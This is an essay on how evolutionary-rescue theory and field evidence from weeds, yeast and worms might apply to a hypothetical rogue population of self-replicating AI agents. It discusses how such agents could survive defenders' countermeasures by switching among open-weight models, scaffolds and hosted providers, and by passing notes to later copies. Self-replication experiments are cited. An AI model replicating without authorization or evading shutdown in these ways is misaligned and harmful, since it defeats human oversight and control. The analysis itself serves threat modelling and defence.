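# Existing variety among open-weight models and agent software as a source of fast adaptation for rogue AI populations

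## The question and the terms it uses

Evolutionary biologists distinguish two ways a population can adapt to a sudden threat. It can use differences its members already have, or it can wait for new ones to appear, which may take too long if the population is shrinking. The same distinction matters in AI safety. Anyone can download many AI models, altered versions of those models, and programs that turn a model into an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. If a set of AI agents ever copied themselves and kept running without human authorization (a *rogue population*), they might use this public variety to adapt when people tried to stop them, instead of waiting for new differences to appear.

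Suppose a thousand such agents are running on machines around the world. Seven hundred use one freely downloadable model, 250 use another, and the last fifty use a mix of others. Defenders find a way to stop agents that run on the two common models, and within a day 950 are gone. The fifty survivors were already running other models, perhaps only because those models fit the machines they were on. If they can still copy themselves faster than defenders remove them, the population recovers, and the same countermeasure no longer works on it. A *countermeasure* here is any human action that lowers the survival or copying rate of rogue agents. This example is invented. The open question is whether a real population would include agents like the fifty survivors, and whether those agents would be capable.

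### What can differ between two agents

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contrasts these models with closed ones, which people can use through a chatbot or a programming interface but whose weights are hidden. The website Hugging Face is the largest public repository of models.

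Some of the models there are *base models*, which a developer trained from scratch. Many others are *derivatives*, which people make from existing models in several ways. *Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new material. An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the original ones. A *merge* combines the parameters of several models into one. *Quantization* stores the parameters at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Laufer and colleagues trace the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. When they took their snapshot, the family had 147 members: the base model and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. Eighteen of the derivatives came directly from the base model, and thirteen of those were quantizations.

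These changes differ in how much of the agent they alter. Replacing the base model can change nearly everything, including the agent's abilities, how much memory it needs and which requests it complies with. Fine-tuning mostly changes abilities and behaviour and leaves the memory requirement about the same. Quantization mostly reduces the memory requirement. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 13.5 at four bits, plus working memory while it runs. That difference can determine whether it needs a data-centre processor or fits on a good consumer graphics card. The rounding also changes the model's outputs somewhat, but a quantized copy still has what the original learned in training, so a countermeasure that exploits something learned in training may well stop both the original and the copy.

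Behaviour is harder to define as a trait than memory is. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, asked various models to copy themselves onto other machines in a test network and recorded how often each refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, while a smaller relative, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, never refused in 31 runs. Such a difference could matter to a population of agents, but the setting changed the refusal rate at least as much as the choice of model did. The larger model refused in none of 114 runs against a second target and in 78% of 421 runs at the third stage of the experiment. The two models also ran inside different agent software, which makes them harder still to compare.

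That software is the *scaffold*, also called an agent framework or a harness. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold gives it tools, a memory, and a loop in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, uses a few plain text files in the agent's workspace to give the model a lasting identity, a memory and a set of capabilities. The agent reads the identity file at the start of every session. Changing the scaffold can change what an agent accomplishes even when the model stays the same.

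The choice of scaffold also affects which bugs an agent has. A scaffold is ordinary software, and often a lot of it. The essay *Personality self-replicators* (March 2026) puts OpenClaw at about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words, and its author doubts that any human is familiar with all of it. The essay lists security flaws in a scaffold as one way to shut agents down, but cautions that developers patch scaffolds quickly. If defenders exploit such a flaw, they might therefore shut down agents on that scaffold whatever their weights, while agents with the same weights on other scaffolds could keep running.

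### Variants that exist and variants that must appear

Suppose a farmer sprays a barn with insecticide and kills nearly all the flies. The few survivors already carried a version of a gene that protects against the poison. It didn't help them before the spraying, and may have been a slight handicap. Now they are the only flies breeding, and some weeks later the barn is full of resistant flies. *Standing variation* is the biologists' term for heritable differences already present in a population when its environment changes.

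If no fly in the barn carried the protective version, the population would need a *new mutation*, a heritable difference that first appears after the environment has changed. Mutations occur in living, breeding flies, so the chance of a new one falls each day as the population shrinks.

Biologists call it *evolutionary rescue* when a shrinking population survives because a variant that can grow in the new conditions spreads in time. The variant can already be present when conditions change (standing variation) or arise by a new mutation. In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) describe a U-shaped curve in population size, which falls as the vulnerable majority dies off and rises again as the resistant minority multiplies. They follow the biologist John Maynard Smith in describing adaptation under these conditions as a "race against extinction". They also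 list insecticide resistance among the human-induced changes that often involve a single gene.

Some features of their account carry over to the thousand agents. The rescuing variant has to be rare at first, because a population in which it was common would never have been in much danger. Resistant flies must also more than replace themselves, not just die more slowly. Likewise, fifty surviving agents that run but cannot make further copies would not rescue the population. Finally, rare variants often disappear by chance. A spider may eat the only resistant fly before it lays any eggs, so a population with one copy of the right variant is much less likely to be rescued than one with thirty.

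A *lineage* of AI agents is a line of copies that inherit weights, instructions or scaffold from one another. Heritable traits can therefore include things that earlier copies found out and passed on in their instructions. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports a test of this by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Copies of a small open-weight model read notes left by earlier copies, and by the fifth generation the success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. If an agent wrote such a note after a countermeasure arrived, and the note helped its descendants cope, it would count as a new mutation in the sense used here. Unlike a mutation in flies, it would have been worked out on purpose. The faster agents can devise such responses, the less their initial variety matters.

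### Carrying a model or renting one

How easily an agent can change its model depends on where the model runs.

Many agents are provider-dependent, which means they send text to a company that runs the model on its own computers and charges for the responses. *Personality self-replicators* is mostly about these agents. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and the rest of the framework is free to download. The essay allows a generous megabyte for such files and compares it with the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which take up roughly a terabyte, a million times as much. Such an agent can switch to a different model or provider and keep everything that its copies inherit.

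Such an agent needs a provider willing to serve it and a way to pay. In March 2026 the essay's author thought that only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent going for long, which would let a small number of companies cut such agents off. Those companies may have less control now. In experiments that Air and colleagues published in May, some open-weight models copied themselves and their software onto other machines without human help, although they did this on a simplified test network and the experiments didn't show that they could operate independently for weeks.

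Weight-carrying agents bring the model with them. Air and colleagues point out that each finished copy runs its model locally and depends on no outside service. It has no provider account that could be closed. But the weights are large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B come to about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs processors that can run them. To change models, such an agent must obtain another large set of files and have hardware that suits it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a research post from Anthropic, note that a self-copying agent could also download its weights afresh from a public hub. A lineage that relied on this would again depend on an outside service, since the hub could take the model down.

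An agent could rent a model while that works and switch to a downloaded one when it no longer does. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. Each successful copy therefore ran on a different model from the agent that made it. By the definition above, parent and copy still belong to one lineage if the copy inherited the parent's scaffold or instructions.

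The same countermeasure can therefore stop one agent and have no effect on another. Closing accounts at model providers would hurt agents that rent access to a model, but not agents that carry their own weights. A shortage of suitable graphics processors would hurt agents that carry their own weights, but not those that rent access.

### What would have to be true

No self-sustaining rogue population is known. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, split autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on new computers, and persisting there. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but managed many of the component tasks and were improving fast.

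By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman were arguing that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. In their tests, models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence, though The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some of the security steps from those tests. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that none of this shows autonomous replication is happening in the real world. Outside experts disagreed about how much to read into it. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint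 of vendor exaggeration", and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who thought the possibility worth considering but its likelihood unknown. At the end of the month, Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future threat, and a less novel one than Anthropic's warning suggested.

The worry about ready-made variety concerns a rogue AI population that may never exist. Even in principle, the worry is sound only if four conditions hold: variants are available, they can do the job, they do not all fail together, and a lineage can incorporate them in time.

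The availability of variants is the least doubtful. The *public pool*, meaning all the models and scaffolds that can be freely downloaded, whether or not any rogue agent runs them, is very large, but most of what is in it could not run an agent at all. The most downloaded model in the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues took, for example, was a detector of explicit images. The relevant count is therefore of *usable variants*, meaning combinations of model and scaffold able to keep a rogue lineage going on hardware it could obtain. Even a model from a good family may not be usable. Air and colleagues tested two successive Qwen models of the same size, and only the newer one ever produced a working copy.

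The usable variants may also share a weakness. *Correlated failure* is the tendency of different models to fail on the same inputs or under the same countermeasure. Suppose each of ten variants has a one-in-ten chance of surviving some countermeasure. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. If they all survive or fail together, it is 10%, the same as for a single variant. *Effective diversity* is the number of independently failing variants that would give the same chance of at least one surviving as the actual, correlated set. The thirteen quantizations made directly from IBM's Granite model count as thirteen catalogue entries, but their effective diversity could be close to one against a countermeasure aimed at what they all learned in training.

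The analogy with flies is weakest on timing. Standing variation is variation inside the population, so it doesn't include a model on a public website that no rogue agent is running. If a lineage fetches that model after the countermeasure arrives, the event looks more like a resistant fly arriving from the next farm than one surviving the spray, and Orr and Unckless's analysis leaves out migration. Fetching a model may still be much quicker than making one. But an agent that has already stopped can't download anything, so the switch has to come from agents that the countermeasure has not yet reached, or from copies that were already running something else.

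## When existing variants save a population: the mathematics

Biologists have calculated when a few survivors can rebuild a living population. The same arithmetic helps answer whether fifty surviving agents out of a thousand, or only one, could rebuild theirs. The answer depends on how fast the population shrinks, how well the rescuing variant grows, how many copies of it exist at the start, and how often mutation produces more.

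### A shrinking majority and a growing minority

Orr and Unckless begin with a population of N₀ individuals, nearly all of the ordinary type. The environment changes suddenly and then stays constant. From then on, each ordinary individual leaves 1 − r surviving offspring on average, so the ordinary type shrinks by a fraction r every generation. Carriers of a rare variant leave 1 + s times as many, or (1 − r)(1 + s), which is close to 1 + s − r when r and s are small. The variant can therefore grow only if s is greater than r.

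In one of their examples, N₀ is 10,000, r is 0.00333 and s is 0.01. The ordinary type shrinks by a third of a percent each generation, so it halves in about 208 generations. Carriers of the variant leave 1.0067 offspring on average, so their number should grow by two thirds of a percent per generation.

Chance can still remove a rare variant, as when a spider eats the only resistant fly. The doctoral thesis *Models of adaptation and speciation* (Pennings, 2007) calculates how often this happens in a simple case.

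Suppose every individual leaves either no offspring or two, and a carrier has a 55% chance of leaving two, so carriers average 1.1. Let L be the chance that a carrier's line eventually dies out. It dies out at once with probability 0.45. Otherwise there are two offspring, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability L². So L = 0.45 + 0.55 L², which gives L ≈ 0.82. Even with a 10% advantage, which is very large for living populations, a single carrier founds a lasting line only about 18% of the time.

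For a small surplus d in place of 0.1, the same calculation gives a survival chance of about 2d. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published this rule in 1927. In the shrinking population the surplus is s − r, so the chance that each copy of the variant founds a lasting line is about 2(s − r). In the example by Orr and Unckless, that chance is 0.0133, or one in 75.

Haldane's rule assumes that offspring are spread fairly evenly among individuals. If most individuals leave no offspring and a few leave many, rare variants die out more often. When Pennings changes the example so that individuals leave either no offspring or four, with carriers still averaging 1.1, the variant's chance of survival drops from 18% to 6%.

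### Rescue by copies that already exist

Let p₀ be the fraction of the population that carries the variant when the environment changes. There are then N₀p₀ copies. They fail to rescue the population only if every one of their lines dies out. If the lines succeed or fail independently, the chance of that is 1 − 2(s − r) multiplied by itself N₀p₀ times, which is very nearly exp(−2N₀p₀(s − r)). Here exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The chance of rescue from existing copies is therefore

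P(existing) ≈ 1 − exp(−2N₀p₀(s − r)).

The quantity inside the brackets after the minus sign is the expected number of successful lines, which is the number of copies times the chance that each succeeds. When that number is small, the chance of rescue is about equal to it. When it is three, rescue is about 95% likely.

### Rescue by new mutation

Now suppose that no copy exists at the start, and that each ordinary individual has a chance u of producing one by mutation in each generation. The calculation, which Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, set out in detail, has one extra step, because the supply of mutations shrinks along with the population. In generation t there are about N₀(1 − r)^t ordinary individuals left. Adding these up over all generations until extinction gives N₀/r, the total number of individuals that ever get a chance to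 mutate. The expected number of new copies is u times that total, or N₀u/r. Each has the same chance 2(s − r) of founding a lasting line, so

P(new) ≈ 1 − exp(−2N₀u(s − r)/r).

In the example, a population that starts at 10,000 and shrinks by a third of a percent per generation will include about three million individuals in total before it dies out. At a mutation rate of one in a million, about three new copies of the rescuing mutation will arise, with a 3.9% chance that at least one succeeds. According to the 2008 paper's formula for the timing of rescue, half of all rescuing mutations arise before the ordinary type has halved in number.

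This limits what new mutation can do. As a population shrinks, it has fewer individuals in which a mutation could occur, so new mutations arise less often the longer the decline lasts.

### When existing copies matter more

The two formulas differ only in the number of copies. Existing variation provides N₀p₀ of them, and new mutation provides N₀u/r. Existing variation is the likelier source of rescue when its number is larger, which means when

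p₀ > u/r.

In the example, u/r is 0.0003, or three copies among 10,000 individuals. With three existing copies, each source gives about a 4% chance of rescue. With a hundred, the existing copies alone give about a 74% chance. The table shows the results of the two formulas for a range of starting numbers, and its last column gives the chance of rescue from either source.

| Copies at the start | Rescue by an existing copy | Rescue from either source |
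|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 30 | 33% | 36% |
| 100 | 74% | 75% |
| 225 | 95% | 95% |

Orr and Unckless checked the threshold against 100,000 simulated populations and found close agreement, though the formula is an approximation.

The threshold doesn't depend on the population's size or the variant's advantage, because both affect the two sources equally. But both affect how likely rescue is. A variant at a frequency of 1% has a good chance of saving a population of 10,000, where it has 100 copies, but a smaller chance of saving a population of 300, where it has three.

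A faster decline makes it harder for any carrier to multiply, but it also leaves fewer chances for new copies to arise, so existing copies matter more relative to new ones. Suppose the environment kills half of the ordinary individuals each generation instead of a third of a percent. Only 20,000 individuals then ever get a chance to mutate, instead of three million, and the expected number of new copies falls from three to 0.02. One existing copy, provided its carriers can still multiply, now counts for fifty times as much as all future mutations. The countermeasure that removed 950 of the thousand imagined agents in a day would cause an even faster decline. If agents produced new differences only by accident, differences that arose afterwards would rarely rescue the population, although agents that devised responses on purpose would not be limited by a fixed mutation rate.

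### What the variant cost beforehand

So far we have taken p₀ as given, but in a living population it depends on how the variant affected its carriers before the environment changed. Many resistance genes slightly harm their carriers when no poison is present. Mutation keeps adding copies of such a gene while selection removes them, and its frequency settles where the two rates match, which biologists call *mutation-selection balance*. If mutation adds copies at rate u and carriers leave a fraction c fewer offspring each generation, the balance is at p₀ = u/c.

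With p₀ = u/c, the threshold becomes u/c > u/r, so existing copies are the more likely source of rescue when c is smaller than r. This means the variant must have harmed its carriers less before the change than the change harms everyone else. The mutation rate u cancels because more frequent mutation helps both sources equally.

That result somewhat overstates the contribution of existing variation, because it treats u/c as the frequency in every population when it is only the average. In the running example, with c equal to r, the average is three copies. But mutations to the variant are so rare in a population of this size that roughly nine populations in ten would hold no copy when the environment changed, and the tenth would hold about thirty. Thirty copies in one population raise the overall chance of rescue less than the same copies spread across ten, since a population needs only one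 successful line. The formula in Orr and Unckless's 2008 paper accounts for this, which lowers the chance of rescue from existing copies in this example from 3.9% to 2.2%. Existing copies then contribute at least as much as new mutation only if c is below about 0.001, less than a third of the limit from the simpler calculation.

Variants that had not reduced fitness before the environment changed are much more likely to save a population. The same paper gives figures for a population of 10,000 in which r is 0.01, s is 0.03 and the mutation rate is again one in a million. New mutations rescue it 3.9% of the time, existing variants that had reduced fitness by 0.01 rescue it 2.2% of the time, and existing variants that had been neutral rescue it 10.5% of the time. Orr and Unckless therefore ask how often a variant that made no difference in the old environment becomes decisive in the new one.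 For rogue agents, the corresponding question would be whether running an uncommon model had been a handicap. If it made copying slower or less reliable, few agents would be running one when the countermeasure arrived.

### How the supply of mutations compares with the advantage

Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft Sweeps*, studied the same two sources in a different setting. Their population does not shrink towards extinction, and their calculations give the chance that a newly beneficial variant takes over, not the chance that the population survives. They also let the starting frequency vary by chance from the outset. The paper forms the first chapter of the thesis by Pennings, where the chance of success from existing variation appears as

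P ≈ 1 − exp(−Θ ln(1 + R)).

Θ (theta) measures the supply of mutations. It is twice the number of new copies that mutation adds to the whole population each generation, so a large population or a high mutation rate makes it large. R compares the variant's advantage after the change with what held its frequency down before. For an individual carrying one copy,

R = advantage afterwards / (cost beforehand + 1/(4N)),

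where N is the size of the population. The small term 1/(4N) stands for chance, which keeps even a harmless variant from growing steadily.

The chance that the variant takes over depends much more on Θ than on R, because R appears only inside a logarithm. If Θ is 0.04 and R is 10, the variant takes over 9% of the time. Raising R a hundredfold, to 1,000, brings that to 24%. Keeping R at 10 and raising Θ just tenfold, to 0.4, brings it to 62%. How good the variant is therefore matters less than one would expect, and whether it is present, and in how many copies, depends mostly on how fast the population has been generating it.

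It matters less because existing variants have already had time to multiply by chance. Suppose a population has 50,000 copies of a gene, and a variant now gives its carriers an advantage of 0.1%. By Haldane's rule, a single new copy has a 0.2% chance of taking over. If the variant was previously neutral and already present in the population, a formula in the same chapter puts the chance at about 43%. The second figure assumes the variant is present, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two sources. But it does show that a variant with a small advantage, which is nearly always lost when it starts as a single copy, is much safer once chance has carried it to a few thousand copies.

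Hermisson and Pennings also show that existing variation has a limited benefit in a population that keeps its size. In the time an existing variant takes to spread through everyone, it is at least as likely that a new copy destined to succeed would have arisen by mutation anyway. They find that existing variation gives a long head start only when the population shrinks sharply after the environment changes, because a smaller population produces fewer mutations. A countermeasure that barely reduced a rogue population would therefore leave time for new differences to arise, and the initial variety would matter less.

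### Three separate advantages

Barrett and Schluter (2008) give three reasons why existing variation might help a population adapt. Beneficial variants are available immediately, they usually start at higher frequencies than new mutations, and past selection may already have tested them. A population can have one of these advantages without the others, though people often treat them as the same.

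A population recovers sooner if the variant that rescues it already exists, because it doesn't have to wait for a new mutation. By Orr and Unckless's formulas, a population in the running example that is rescued by a few existing copies starts growing again after about 420 generations on average, at a low point of about 3,700 individuals. If a new mutation rescues it, recovery starts after about 530 generations, at about 2,600 individuals. The head start of about 110 generations is useful but not overwhelming. These figures describe only the populations that recover, which tend to be those where the variant was lucky early on. On average, a successful line in this example grows as though it had begun with 75 copies instead of one, so judging the variant by rescued populations alone would overestimate how fast it normally grows.

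Starting with more copies protects against bad luck. This explains the rise in the table from 1.3% with one copy to 74% with a hundred, since the copies don't differ in timing or quality. A population with a single existing copy can use it immediately but gets almost none of this protection.

Barrett and Schluter suggest that selection may have already tested an existing variant in past environments or in another part of the species' range. The rescue formulas leave this out because they give existing and new copies the same advantage s. Including it would favor existing variation only to the extent that the earlier tests resembled the new threat. If thousands of people already use an open-weight model to write code, an agent that switched to it could expect it to run. But ordinary use would not have tested whether the model withstands a new countermeasure.

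### Soft and hard sweeps

Biologists call it a *selective sweep* when a beneficial variant spreads through a population and carries the surrounding DNA along with it. In a *hard sweep*, every carrier at the end descends from one copy of the variant, while in a *soft sweep* they descend from two or more copies. Those copies may come from separate mutations, or from a single older mutation that had already multiplied when the environment changed.

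Soft sweeps aren't a reliable sign of existing variation, because new mutations can also produce them if a second copy arises while the first is still spreading. Pennings and Hermisson, in *Soft Sweeps II* (2006), show that how often this happens depends mainly on the mutation supply Θ. Soft sweeps from repeated mutation are rare when Θ is below about 0.01, and almost all sweeps are soft when it is above 1. Repeated migration of a variant from another population can have similar results. Existing variation can also lead to a hard sweep, if only one of the original copies leaves lasting descendants. Messer and Petrov (2013), in *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps*, expect soft sweeps to be common where organisms adapt quickly to pesticides or antibiotics.

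After a hard sweep, all survivors share one ancestor's version of the surrounding DNA, including any weakness in it. After a soft sweep from separate mutations, several versions survive, and Pennings and Hermisson point out that a later change in the environment could select among them. Rogue agents copy themselves whole, so the difference between hard and soft sweeps might be greater for them. If a population recovered from a single surviving agent, all its members would at first have that agent's model and scaffold, and a flaw in either could be used against all of them. If it recovered from several agents running different software, it would be more varied when the next countermeasure came.

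### What the formulas assume

Some of the simplifications in the rescue formulas make rescue look more likely than it would be, and others make it look less likely.

Orr and Unckless assume that a change at one place in the genome is enough to save a population. They consider this reasonable for many sudden threats of human origin, and they propose testing the theory on microbes in the laboratory. Their model omits survival through small changes in many genes at once, as well as migration, which could bring in a rescuing variant from elsewhere. Both omissions could make the formulas understate the chance of rescue. The 2008 paper shows how to extend the calculation to cases where any one of several genes could save the population, which then dies out only if none of them does.

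The model also assumes that the variant is rare at the start and that the environment changes abruptly and then stays constant. The assumption about the environment fits a single application of insecticide better than an opponent who watches the survivors and responds, since each response could make a growing variant shrink. Carriers in the model also multiply at full speed until the population reaches its maximum size. When Orr and Unckless simulated populations in which crowding slowed this growth, survival became less likely, because most new mutations arise early, while the population is still large.

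For software, the most questionable assumption may be that copies succeed or fail independently. Suppose each of the fifty surviving agents leaves either no successors or two, with an average of 1.1. Each then has an 18% chance of founding a lasting line, as in the earlier calculation. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all fifty lines die out is about one in 23,000. But if defenders find a weakness that all fifty share, having fifty agents no longer protects the population.

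## Evidence from weeds, yeast and crops

The formulas give the chance of rescue for a population that starts with a known number of copies of the rescuing variant. Biologists need fieldwork to find out whether real populations hold any such copies before a new threat arrives. Weeds are well suited to this work because farmers spray them with the same chemicals year after year, and biologists know which genetic changes make a plant resistant.

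### Blackgrass in European fields

Blackgrass is a weed of cereal fields, and herbicide resistance has made it the most expensive weed of its kind in Europe. Several herbicides kill it by blocking an enzyme called ACCase, which plants need to make fatty acids. A single mutation in the ACCase gene can protect the enzyme from these herbicides and still leave it working.

*Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass* (Kersten, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studied 47 European populations. Forty-four came from farmers who suspected resistance, and three were reference populations that herbicides still killed. The sample can therefore show how resistance arises, but not how common it is.

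The researchers read the whole ACCase gene, about 13,200 letters of DNA, in 1,046 plants. A *haplotype* is one version of a stretch of DNA. If all the resistant plants in a field share a haplotype, they probably inherited their resistance from one ancestor. In 27 of the populations, some plants had a known resistance mutation in ACCase, and 23 of those populations had at least two resistant haplotypes. In one field, ten resistant haplotypes had arisen independently. The four populations with only one resistant haplotype had it in fewer than 10% of the sequences, so resistance may have only begun to spread there.

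Soft sweeps are evidently normal in blackgrass, but they don't show whether resistance arose before or after spraying began. To find out which was more likely, Kersten and colleagues simulated populations of 42,000 plants, the largest size they had estimated from the DNA of their field populations. They simulated 30 generations of spraying, in which plants with a resistance mutation were 20 times as likely as other plants to survive each treatment.

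Resistance came from existing variation in 25.5% of the simulation runs and from new mutation alone in 4.2%. With twice as many plants, the figures were 40.3% and 5.7%. New mutations often disappeared by chance while still rare, and those that survived spread slowly for the first 10 to 15 generations. Real grass weeds have sometimes become resistant within three or four generations, which is hard to explain if they had to wait for a mutation first.

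The simulations still produced much less diversity than the fields contained. At the smaller population size, even when resistance could predate the spraying, only 41 of 1,000 runs produced two or more independent resistance mutations, and none produced more than four. When resistance could arise only after spraying began, just one run produced two. Existing variation therefore explains the diversity better than new mutation does, but both predict too little of it. Kersten and colleagues think the true populations are larger than the DNA suggests, which is plausible, since years of spraying had already shrunk them.

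Pollen or seed from other fields may also have brought in some of the resistance. A third of the resistant haplotypes occurred in more than one population, but Kersten and colleagues say they would need much longer stretches of DNA to measure how much resistance had moved between fields. There is better evidence for this route in weedy rice, which grows among cultivated rice. Brazilian farmers have grown herbicide-resistant rice for nearly two decades, and the weed can acquire resistance by crossing with the crop as well as by its own mutations. Turra, Angonese and colleagues (2026), in *Legacy of Recurrent Gene Flow and Evidence of Independent Evolution*, screened 200 samples of the weed and report evidence of both. Resistance from the crop comes from outside the weed population, much as a model downloaded from a public website comes from outside a rogue AI population.

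### Resistance older than the herbicide

A more direct test is to look for resistance in plants that nobody has ever sprayed. Few such blackgrass populations remain, so *DNA Analysis of Herbarium Specimens of the Grass Weed Alopecurus myosuroides* (Délye, Deulvot and Chauvel, 2013) used dried plants from collections in Dijon, Montpellier and Geneva. The study tested 734 specimens, collected between 1788 and 1975, for one particular ACCase mutation, and 685 yielded usable DNA. One plant, collected near Bordeaux in July 1888, carried the mutation on one of its two copies of the gene, 90 years before the first herbicide of this type reached French farmers.

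Because modern DNA could have contaminated the sample, the researchers extracted the DNA in a building where nobody had handled plant DNA before. They also repeated the whole analysis from the original leaf and got the same result.

The estimated frequency of the mutation, one gene copy in 1,370, is rough because it rests on a single mutant plant. The 99% confidence interval runs from about one in 38,000 to one in 214. Even the bottom of that range is more than 10,000 times the one in a billion that researchers had previously assumed for unsprayed weeds. Délye and colleagues mention a possible bias, since botanists liked to collect vigorous plants and the same mutation makes a related grass grow more vigorously.

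They also chose a mutation that earlier studies had found harmless to blackgrass, so their result is weak evidence about mutations that weaken the plant. In the field survey by Kersten and colleagues, the most common resistance mutation was the one from the 1888 specimen, and two mutations that reduce fitness in other species were less common, as the theory predicts.

Kersten and colleagues cite two other searches for herbicide resistance, with opposite results. In ryegrass populations that had never been exposed to the herbicide sulfometuron-methyl, about one plant in 10,000 was resistant to it. At that rate, a field with a million plants would have about a hundred resistant ones before the first spraying. In grain amaranth, researchers screened 70 million plants and found no spontaneous resistance. At the ryegrass rate, they would have found about 7,000 resistant plants.

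The amaranth study tested how often resistance arises by mutation, and its result suggests a rate no higher than roughly one in 70 million. This supports the view that waiting for a new mutation is slow, but it also means that this very large population had no resistant plants to begin with. The species and the tests differed, so the two frequencies aren't strictly comparable, but evidently even a large population may not contain the right variant.

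### Yeast with variety from the start

Laboratory researchers can choose how much variety a population starts with. For *The Dynamics of Adaptation to Stress from Standing Genetic Variation* (2022), Ament-Velásquez, Gilchrist and colleagues crossed two strains of baker's yeast to make founding populations with millions of genetically different cells. They then let the yeast reproduce asexually for up to 1,000 generations in four environments: salt, alcohol, and two doses of lithium acetate.

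Salt and the higher lithium dose were by far the harshest conditions. Populations in both more than doubled their fitness, measured as cell density after a day of growth. In salt, 76% of the gain came in the first 100 generations, and at the higher lithium dose all of it did. At the lower lithium dose, fitness rose by only 15%, and about a quarter of that came in the first 100 generations. In alcohol, 89% of the gain came that early, but this figure means little because three of the four surviving populations ended up not measurably fitter than their founders. Another alcohol population died out within the first 100 generations.

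The early gains probably came from existing variation, since new mutations rarely have time to become common in under 100 generations. New mutations mattered more later. Sixty-two of them reached a frequency above 35% in at least one population, and seven separate mutations occurred in the same gene, which would be very unlikely if they gave no benefit. Populations in the same environment also became less alike, with significant differences in fitness in 16% of comparisons between them at generation 100 and 48% at generation 700.

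Existing variation can also run out. In four of the five populations at the higher lithium dose, it disappeared almost immediately, apparently because a single genotype had taken over. *Embracing Complexity* (Burke 2023), a review of such experiments, explains that in asexual populations the best clone replaces all the others, and the variety in the rest of their DNA is lost with them. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the DNA each time, so a beneficial variant can spread without wiping out variety elsewhere in the genome. Agents that copied themselves whole would be more like the asexual yeast.

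Burke also describes an experiment in which researchers selected yeast for surviving freezing and thawing. The response came from one region of the genome, and only one of the four founding strains, a wild one from North American soil, had the helpful version. In other experiments, with populations made from 18 strains, adaptation to various stresses was almost always associated with the DNA of just one founder. But adding founders doesn't always add variety, because some strains mate poorly and leave little of their DNA in the mixture.

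### Sudden and gradual change

The theory of rescue assumes an abrupt change. Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of slowly worsening conditions on the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*. Their populations were genetically diverse, but each worm could reproduce only by fertilizing itself, so its offspring were nearly identical to it. New mutations were unlikely to contribute much over the 50 generations of the main experiment.

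Four populations of 10,000 worms went straight into very salty conditions. Seven others reached the same saltiness in small steps over 35 generations and stayed there for 15 more. After the sudden change, one lineage spread consistently. Under gradual change, a different lineage spread first because it grew better at low and moderate salt levels. It began to become less common only after the salt had become severe. When the researchers tested the two lineages separately, the advantage switched from one to the other at about three quarters of the final salt concentration.

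By then, the lineage that was best in high salt might have disappeared. Guzella and colleagues took the seven gradual populations as they were at generation 35 and kept descendants of each in high salt for another 30 generations, some in large populations and some in small ones. The best lineage never spread in the descendants of three of the seven populations. It spread in all the descendants of one population, and in the descendants of the other three it spread at only one of the two population sizes.

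The worms were frozen between the two experiments, and some of the losses may have happened then. The researchers also kept population sizes steady, so the experiment measured which lineages spread, not whether a population survived. Microbes that depend on new mutations usually adapt better when change is slow, because the right mutation has more time to occur. So whether defenders would do better to tighten a countermeasure gradually or all at once would depend on whether a resistant variant already existed and how well it competed while the countermeasure was still weak.

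### The dispute over soft sweeps

Some researchers doubt that soft sweeps are as common as the blackgrass results might suggest. Jensen (2014), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps*, argued that biologists had been too quick to infer them, especially in humans and fruit flies.

Part of Jensen's argument is that a population can contain many copies of a variant and still have a hard sweep. Jensen takes an example from earlier theoretical work, in which a population of 10,000 has 20 copies of a mildly harmful variant when the environment changes to favour it. If the variant takes over, there is a 96% chance that every carrier will descend from a single one of those copies. For a variant just as harmful before the change and just as helpful after it, the population would need to exceed 150,000, with more than 300 copies, before a soft sweep became more likely than a hard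 one.

Harmful variants tend to stay rare, and Jensen cites measurements showing that most resistance mutations harm their carriers. Of 665 antibiotic-resistance mutations in one bacterium, more than 95% were harmful without the antibiotic. At one fruit fly gene, variants that protect against pesticides reduce fitness by 5 to 20% without the pesticide. The harmless mutation in the 1888 blackgrass may therefore be unusual, although Jensen grants that mutations with large effects are easier to study and may be more harmful than most.

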